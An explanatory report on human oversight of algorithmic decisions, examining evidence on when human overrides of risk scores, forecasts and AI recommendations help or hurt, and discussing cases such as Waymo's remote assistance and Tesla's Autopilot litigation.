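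The better and worse judges overrode the software about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used facts that the software did not take into account. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Unrelated events also affected the worse judges more. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges' release rate for other defendants fell to about 12 percentage points below its earlier level, while the better judges' rate stayed about the same.

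These judges had little opportunity to learn anything beyond what was in the file. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Judges who hold longer hearings might make better overrides, or they might pick up more misleading impressions.

A randomised trial of another bail tool was less favourable to the software. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports that showing a judge the tool's recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held strictness constant and compared how well defendants were ranked by risk. Ben-Michael counted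 right and wrong decisions, which also depend on the threshold for demanding cash. A tool that ranks defendants well but uses the wrong threshold could outperform judges on the first measure and still make more wrong decisions than they do. The language model in the trial is also at least two years old, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

Dyevre's review of the wider literature concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far.

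People almost never override some tools. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that prison staff in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, which predicts whether inmates will reoffend, although only 18% of its positive predictions come true. Counting good and bad overrides first requires a definition of a wrong rating. If every positive prediction that doesn't come true is wrong, putting *p* = 0.18 into the formula gives a threshold of about 0.22, at which even random overrides of those predictions would do more good than harm. But an inmate with an 18% chance of reoffending may still be a high risk compared with other inmates, in which case the label is correct. The 96.8% also covers all of RisCanvi's ratings, not just the high ones.

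### Adjusting a forecast

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which the right answer was always known, whereas in court it often isn't. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test, on a scale of 100. For each teenager, they saw a profile with nine facts, such as the family's social and economic status and the teenager's favourite subject.

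Participants chose to get forecasts from either a statistical model or another person. Sele and Chugunova had picked human forecasts that never differed from the model's by more than two points, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group of 108 had to accept the forecast they received, while the other 184 participants could change it.

Participants chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts (about 73% of the time) than when they had to accept them (66%). But the adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse on average, raising the error from 17.4 points to 18.0. Participants who could make adjustments were nonetheless more confident in their answers.

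Participants were also worst at correcting large errors, which is what people most want a human monitor to do. When a forecast was off by at least 26 points, they changed it 60% of the time, compared with 64% for smaller errors, and their changes were smaller too. A student whose result is far from the forecast probably has a misleading profile, and participants had only the profile, so they couldn't tell when an apparently ordinary student was exceptional at maths.

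The people in the experiment therefore had no expertise and knew nothing that the model did not. The experiment is good evidence that such people should leave the forecast alone, but weaker evidence about a caseworker who can telephone an employer. The loss of 0.6 points is also small enough that greater uptake could offset it. Choosing the model brought no benefit in the experiment, because the human source was just as good. If the model had been about nine points more accurate, the extra 7% of choices in its favour would have roughly made up for the damage from adjustments. An organisation whose staff would otherwise refuse to use a much better tool might sensibly let them adjust its output, even though some adjustments would make it worse.

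### Better than either alone?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the first comparison applies and supports giving that person the software. If the employer is free to let the software decide, the second comparison suggests that combining the two will often produce worse results than using the better one alone.

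The average conceals a split that matters more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
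| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so the threshold for useful overrides was about 2.7 in each. In the bird task, the final answers were 17 percentage points more accurate than the AI's, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. In the review task, people overturned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the results of both tasks.

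Combining people and AI lowered performance on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and raised it on tasks such as writing text or making images (0.19), though the gains could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but three are too few to establish much.

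A newer analysis of the same research gives more reason for hope. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that most gave participants no chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers.

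With such feedback, the combination slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it did slightly worse (−0.17), although neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). However, the 0.30 figure is based on only 24 results, and no experiment had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the papers may have contributed to the better results with feedback.

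Even so, this is a fair criticism of how much people have read into the 2024 average. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, for instance, never learned how any teenager had scored, so they could not discover that their adjustments were making things worse. Many real operators are in the same position. A caseworker hears about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and a bail judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved.

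### Lenders, shops and newer AI

Businesses can measure the value of overrides in money, and the results vary. Managers at a car-parts retailer significantly reduced the profitability of an automated tool's decisions when they overrode it, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). Lenders did better in a study by Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), *Machine + Man*, which gave a random half of a large group of lenders a slider to add their own judgement to a machine's credit score. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders followed when lenders departed from the recommended credit limit.

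Such differences may arise partly from what the operator knows. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses on the advice of an AI model. Loan officers added more to profits when decisions drew on "soft" information, which is hard to record on a form, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the shop. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's, as they might if officers earned a bonus for each loan approved.

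Overrides seem to help most when the operator knows something relevant that the software does not. This matches the bail study, in which the best judges made good use of facts that the algorithm left out, and the forecasting experiment, in which nobody had such facts. An operator who only weighs the same facts differently will usually do worse than a good statistical model.

Other recent studies suggest that professionals can do reasonably well. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say at a large European savings bank. The results went against the worry that bankers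 would override the AI for no good reason.

In medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies from 2015 to October 2025, most of which reported benefits from combining people and AI. The studies usually measured short-term performance on a single task rather than patient outcomes. "Benefits" can also mean only that doctors did better with AI than without it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the team outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across all fields.

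Checking AI output has not become easy either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that helping them effectively is far from simple.

The older findings therefore hold in outline, but their accuracy figures do not carry over to current models. For example, the finding that an AI spotted 73% of fake reviews describes an older system. None of these field studies measures professionals working with the strongest models of late 2026, and the relative accuracy of people and AI on any given task may have changed since 2023. If the pattern in the meta-analysis continues, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy on more tasks as models improve. At *p* = 0.99, an operator must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one to improve accuracy.

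But *p* describes a system in a particular office, working with the information that office gives it. Even an excellent model can wrongly recommend refusing a claim if the payslip never reached the file. A caseworker who has the payslip can easily pass a very high threshold on that claim, even if their changes to other claims would only make those decisions worse.

### What accuracy leaves out

All these calculations need a right answer to compare with, and sometimes there isn't one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of someone who oversees hiring software under the EU's AI Act. The supplier may have tested the software against a statistical definition of fairness, but the overseer must protect candidates' rights under discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' intuition. If the overseer rejects a recommendation that meets the supplier's definition,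 nobody can look up whether that was an error.

Even when an outcome can be measured, it may not be exactly what matters. The bail study counts new arrests, which depend on where the police are looking as well as on what the defendant has done.

A merciful judge may agree with a prediction and still not want to act on it. In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies to keep those at low risk of reoffending out of jail. Judges still made the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants on either side of the score at which the recommendation changed. Those who just qualified for an alternative to jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the recommendation did influence judges. Yet fewer than half of the people recommended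 for an alternative got one, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the risk score. Courts, however, have traditionally treated youth as grounds for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

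| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | Up 12% | Up 53% |

Under the override formula, a judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score from prison is counted as having overturned a correct recommendation if that person reoffends. But the judge may have understood the risk and thought prison undeserved. In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Better prediction cannot settle whether that trade-off would have been good.

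They also suspect that a reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions, so that some of what looks like poor prediction by bail judges would be leniency. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis separately by age, race, seriousness of the charge and other characteristics, and got similar results. Leniency towards the young therefore does not seem to explain why most judges in that city did worse than the algorithm. The law there also forbids bail judges to consider anything except the risk, whereas a sentencing judge may weigh blame.

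Discretion lets judges show mercy, but they can show it unequally. In the Virginia courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

Averages also hide the value of noticing rare facts. Suppose five of the 1,000 claimants facing refusal lost their documents in a house fire, and all five qualify. A caseworker who notices all five and reverses their refusals raises the office's accuracy by half a percentage point, but six mistaken reversals elsewhere would more than cancel that gain. The caseworker would then have made the office slightly less accurate overall, despite helping five families who qualified. The office could keep that benefit by finding out what led to the six mistakes.

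People also want a human decision-maker so that someone will answer for the result. Experiments rarely test whether this works. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that medical researchers often discuss accountability but seldom measure it. Evidence from courts suggests that a recommendation can change how much blame a judge faces for a mistake. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score gives the judge some protection from blame. Albright studied a court system in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, as one would expect if judges could shift some of the blame for mistakes to the software.

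That can be good if fear of blame had been keeping harmless people in jail. But it means a judge who signs the decision may feel less responsible for it than the signature implies.

More public scrutiny does not necessarily improve overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who had to stand for re-election. These judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed.

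## How do people misread the human's part?

Voters can hold a judge to account for a bail decision only if they know how much of it was the judge's own. People often misjudge this. They may credit a person with judgement that nobody exercised, or overlook a person who did most of the work. Operators and their employers make both mistakes too.

| Who misreads | Sees too much of the human | Sees too little of the human |
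|---|---|---|
| Decision subjects and the public | A refused claimant pictures a caseworker studying a file that got a five-second click | A shopper thinks software placed an order that a clerk typed in |
| Operators | A forecaster trusts personal adjustments that make the forecasts worse | A driver treats a car that needs constant supervision as self-driving |
| Deploying organisations | A manager counts on the caseworker to catch the software's errors | A manager credits the software with results that depend on staff who quietly correct it |

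The forecaster is like the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. Some of these errors are natural guesses, and others benefit someone who could have corrected them.

### Picturing a careful reader

The sentence "a caseworker has reviewed your claim" is true whether the review took half an hour or five seconds. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how much such differences matter to people. They recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant read one of four descriptions of how officials reach decisions, applied to three settings: police predicting where violent crime will happen, schools admitting pupils who are likely to graduate, and officials sending refugees where they are likely to find work. Participants rated each procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

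| Who assesses the case | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Software, and always a person as well | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Software, and sometimes a person as well | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Software alone, with no override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

On average, people preferred software plus a person who always made a separate assessment. They rated an official who usually just followed the software about as highly as one without software. The gap between those two ratings, 4.89 and 4.84, could easily be chance. Even the least popular arrangement scored above the midpoint of the scale.

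Fairness ratings also depended on the setting. Participants rated a police officer working alone as no fairer than software working alone, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest may reflect lost trust in the police after cases such as the murder of George Floyd. Human decisions on school admissions may have scored high because a board made them in that scenario, rather than a single official.

Participants liked combining software with a thorough human assessment partly because they expected the combination to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why they disliked software alone, since they thought it was about as accurate as a person alone but still rated it less fair.

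Every participant read a plain description of what the official did, so these results are not evidence of false belief. The experiment does give a rough idea of how much an organisation could gain from a misunderstanding. An office that checks only some files but lets claimants believe it checks them all might gain the difference between 4.84 and 5.20, about a third of a point. This gain is small, although people who have just lost a payment may care more than people who read about an imaginary one.

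Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) come closer to showing a real misjudgement in *The Human Black-Box*. In three experiments with about 400 people each, they asked some participants to rate how well they understood how a judge assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assesses a video interview, or a radiologist reads a scan. Others rated their understanding of an algorithm doing the same job. Half of each group gave their rating straight away, while the other half first had to explain in detail how the person or algorithm reached a decision.

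People who did not have to explain the decision process first rated their understanding of the judge at 5.35 out of 7 and of the algorithm at 3.96. Among those who did, the ratings were 3.22 and 3.03. The experiments with a recruiter and a radiologist showed the same pattern. Across the three experiments, people rated their understanding of the human higher than that of the algorithm by 1.4 to 1.8 points without explaining first, and by 0.2 to 0.8 points after explaining. Most of the extra understanding that people thought they had of a human decision-maker disappeared once they tried to explain it.

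Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would decide and assume another human does the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that judging a defendant's risk is easy and ordinary people do it well, and others that it is hard and ordinary people do it badly. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points after the explanation task in the first group but by only 0.48 in the second. Their ratings for the algorithm fell by similar amounts in both groups. Asking people to write about how they differed from a radiologist also reduced the illusion of understanding the radiologist, and again made no clear difference for the algorithm.

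These participants overestimated their own understanding, but they were not wrong about who was deciding. Still, if the explanation is right, a claimant who reads in a refusal letter that a caseworker reviewed the file may wrongly assume the caseworker did what the claimant would have done, such as opening the hospital letter and checking the payslip. An office could test this directly by showing claimants its standard letter, asking how long they think the caseworker spent and which documents the caseworker opened, and comparing the answers with its computer logs.

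### Workers nobody sees

Nate was an American shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this "without human intervention", except in a few awkward cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the screen showing the rate, told staff to keep it secret, and raised more than $40 million partly by making these claims.

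Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, adds that Saniger allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that the service would look seamless to them. After a news article questioned the technology in 2022, Saniger reportedly said that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for certain tasks, such as labelling data and completing the awkward cases. Companies more often use that phrase to make the human's part sound bigger, but if the allegation is right, Saniger used it to present a whole workforce as a backup.

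MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports Saniger's plea. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first of its kind heading for trial rather than a settlement. The charges concern what investors believed, but customers had a stake too. Someone who thinks software is filling in a checkout form may not expect a stranger in a call centre to handle their billing details.

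People made the opposite mistake about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In February 2026 the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines. SFist's *Some Waymo robotaxis get assistance from remote workers in the Philippines* (2026) reproduces a social media post that called these workers "remote vehicle operators". According to *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, many news outlets and social media accounts misreported what Peña had said.

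Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff do not watch the cars continuously. When a car is uncertain, it sends a question to a person, and the driving software can accept or reject the answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) mentions one exception, a US-based team that deals with crashes and safety incidents and can move a stopped vehicle.

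Waymo's staffing figures support its denial that people drive its cars remotely. The company had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That adds up to about 11,760 staff hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. The cars drove about ten miles for every ride, so remote staff could have been steering for only a small part of the average journey.

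However, a few seconds of human attention can determine what a car does. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety board, says that the car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

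The agent did not drive the car, but the car set off after the agent's wrong answer. Chiodo and colleagues would probably call the question a real query, since the answer appears to have determined which path the program took. Neither "a human drives it" nor "it drives itself" describes this well. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they do not operate the cars fully by remote control. This stretches the word "driver", but it conveys the agent's influence better than "advice" does.

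*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies developing self-driving vehicles, including Waymo and Tesla, all refused to say how often remote staff step in. Tesla also told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Markey sees the refusals as a reason to doubt the companies' claims of autonomy. The companies could have commercial reasons for keeping the figures private, but without those figures the public has to guess how much human help the cars need.

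### Drivers who think the car is driving

A driver is an operator, and may misread the driver's own part. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into six levels, which also determine what the person has to do:

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
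| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road all the time and take over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions or areas, and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Waymo describes its taxis as level 4. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are level 2, so the driver must be ready to take control at any time, according to Axios' *Drivers have "poor understanding" of limits of self-driving car technology, IIHS finds* (2022). Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in who has to notice a problem. At level 2 the driver does, and the car may give no warning. The two levels can feel identical on an easy stretch of motorway, so drivers have little chance to learn the difference safely.

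The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, surveyed 600 regular users of three such systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Users of all three said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

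Some of these drivers may have known the rules and felt safe ignoring them, so the answers don't measure false belief precisely. Some had also been given a strong hint that they were supposed to pay attention. Autopilot and Super Cruise can lock out a driver who stops paying attention, and Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) says that about 40% of their users reported that the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. The differences between brands are harder to interpret, because the study's abstract, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, suggests that design influences what users expect but warns that the three groups of owners also differ. The figures are four years old, and both the cars and their buyers have changed since.

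An earlier IIHS survey tested what people infer from a system's name when they aren't told the manufacturer. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", against 33% for "ProPILOT Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". The names were misleading, because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving in certain conditions, while Tesla's Autopilot requires hands on the wheel, as IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains.

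But a system's name can't be the whole explanation. Super Cruise sounded the least automatic of the three to people who knew only its name, yet its users were the most comfortable treating it as self-driving. Months of hands-free driving may do more than a name to persuade people that a car drives itself.

### What courts have made of "Autopilot"

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative law judge's findings and ruled that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags “autopilot” as misleading* reports the judge's finding that a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's constant attention, and that this belief was wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

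The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department softened this by putting the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before suspending its right to sell. Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names for years, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. The company had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

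Liability for a crash is a different question, because a driver can be both careless and misled. In April 2019, George McGee bent down to pick up a phone while driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) ("Model S on Autopilot kills bystander"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

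In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation.

Tesla has settled other cases before trial. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports one such settlement in September 2026, over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a fire engine on a Californian motorway in 2023, killing the driver. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026) ("Tesla settles lawsuit over 2023 Autopilot death"), the judge had allowed a claim that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements misrepresented what the system could do. Because Tesla settled, no jury will decide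 whether the name and statements misled this driver.

Proving what many people believed is harder still. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that buyers could not sue as a group without proof that they had all seen the disputed statement on its website. The appeals court later undid the group action, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. A regulator's finding that a name would mislead a reasonable person does not establish what any particular driver thought.

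### What organisations take for granted

Organisations that deploy these systems also have mistaken ideas about what a human reviewer adds. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), the EU regulator's paper on human oversight cited earlier, lists twelve wrong assumptions and gives a case for each. Two are about the technology, seven about how people and technology interact, and three about how people behave.

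| Wrong assumption | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| *Technology:* the system will only meet the conditions it was built for | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| *Interaction:* automation does not influence the person's judgement | Radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
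| No decision is automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's reoffending score |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Outside advisers on the UK's 2020 exam grades could not change how the regulator used its algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
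| Operators have a workable way to override | Polish job centres discouraged or prevented changes to profiles |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| *Behaviour:* operators know what to do | Basque judges and police had too little training to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
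| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Operators intend to do it properly | Australian officials approved automated welfare debt notices under pressure to process large numbers |

Some of these failures reflect the problem Green raises, which is that staff are asked to check a system chosen because it outperforms them. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 and concluded that the operator could at best judge whether the system's decisions looked acceptable.

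The cases prove that each assumption can fail, but the EDPS chose them for that reason, so they don't show how many organisations make these assumptions. The ICO's finding that many employers did not realise their recruitment decisions were solely automated is better evidence of a sincere mistake. The Australian case, known as Robodebt, may not have been a mistake about the human's part, because managers who tell staff to put volume ahead of accuracy have little reason to expect careful review.

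It is also possible to avoid one of these errors and still make another. The Waymo car in Austin stopped and sent its question to a person, which systems often fail to do (see the second row), but the person gave the wrong answer.

An organisation can benefit when outsiders overestimate the human's part. Wilson and colleagues point to incentives in European law. Some data protection rights apply only to solely automated decisions, and an EU proposal on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Such rules give a company a reason to mention a human in the loop but not to describe what that person does. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the human takes part in training the system or in making its decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that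 effect. They say that if a human takes part in decisions without any evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing.

Those are good questions, but the verdict goes a little too far. The benefits office would fail the test if it had never measured whether its caseworker improves anything, even if it sincerely believed in the caseworker and the caseworker was doing well. The comparison with greenwashing suggests that the organisation intends to flatter the product, and showing this would require evidence of what it knew, such as its own records of how long reviews take. Wilson and colleagues also argue mainly from language and earlier research, and do not estimate how common the practice is.

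### Blaming the nearest person

When a partly automated system does harm, people tend to blame whoever was at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Automation takes over the routine work, while the operator keeps the formal responsibility and the duty to step in when something goes wrong. Elish, whom the EDPS quotes, says that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, and cites the crash of an Air France airliner. After a failure, observers assume that the person officially in charge had as much control as the title implies. In a case that Green describes, the Detroit police chief did something similar by blaming investigators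 for a false facial recognition match.

The 2018 Uber crash partly supports Elish. The safety driver was at fault for watching a programme on a phone. But the National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber's design did too little to make sure its drivers were supervising the car. A company that relies on one person to watch the road for hours should expect that person's attention to lapse.

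The person nearest to an accident is sometimes its cause. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Anyone who assumed from the word "Autopilot" that the software was to blame would have underestimated the driver's role.

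Blame does not always fall on the operator alone. The Florida jury divided it between McGee and Tesla, although it took more than six years and the award is still under appeal. Elish's argument describes a tendency and draws on selected accidents, so a few contrary cases do not refute it. They do suggest that courts can assign blame beyond the driver when someone has the money and patience to bring the evidence.

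A practical objection is that some operators would pay less attention if they never took any blame. McGee, for example, could have left the phone on the floor. But blame can make operators more careful only about things they are able to do.

The benefits office is an example of where that limit might lie. Its caseworker has five minutes for each of the 1,000 recommended refusals, but a proper check takes half an hour. The caseworker therefore has time to check only a sixth of the files properly, and these would contain about 33 of the 200 wrong refusals. If only a proper check reveals an error, the other 167 would go out however conscientious the caseworker was. The caseworker could fairly be asked about any of the 33 that slipped through, but questions about the 167 should go to whoever set the schedule.

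## How does understanding of the system change what people do with it?

With more time, the caseworker in the benefits office could open every file, but they still would not learn how the software had reached its recommendation. Caseworkers can be wrong about the software in at least four ways, and each leads to a different mistake.

People may misread a system's output. Suppose a system flags 1,000 claims for refusal, and 200 of those refusals would be wrong. Every flagged claim has a risk score of 90 or more, meaning that it looks riskier than at least 90% of all claims. A caseworker who reads a score of 90 as a 90% chance that the claimant does not qualify will expect at most 100 wrong refusals, and so will probably override too few refusals.

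People may be wrong about which data the software uses. The caseworker described earlier lets a refusal stand because they think the software processed a hospital letter, when the information in it never reached the software.

Users may not know when the software fails. If it repeatedly gets seasonal workers' cases wrong and nobody has told the caseworker, the caseworker will give those files no more attention than any others.

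Users may also be wrong about what happens after they act. A caseworker who wrongly believes that a second official checks every refusal may confirm a doubtful one, expecting that official to make the hard decision.

A line of text on the screen could explain the score, and a list of inputs would show that the software never processes letters. Telling caseworkers when the software fails is harder, because the office has to find that out first.

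### Learning where the software fails

Earlier research cited in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that teams of people and AI tended to perform better when the people had a more accurate mental model of the AI.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues reduce the most useful part of a mental model to a function, *m*: *x* → {T, F}. For each case *x*, the person either trusts the AI to get it right (T) or does not (F). A person with a perfect *m* would accept every correct recommendation and solve only the other cases themselves, which would give the best result the team could achieve, but people have to build *m* from limited experience.

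Suppose 250 of the 1,000 recommended refusals concern seasonal workers, and 150 of the 200 errors are among them. A caseworker who knows this can check those 250 files in 125 hours and correct 150 errors. Checking 250 files at random would take as long and correct about 50.

This knowledge can go out of date. Bansal and colleagues are mainly concerned with updates that make an AI system behave in ways its users do not expect. Here is what could happen if the benefits office installed better software without telling the caseworker what had changed:

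| Wrong refusals | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Among 250 seasonal workers | 150 | 20 |
| Among the other 750 claimants | 50 | 130 |
| Total | 200 | 150 |
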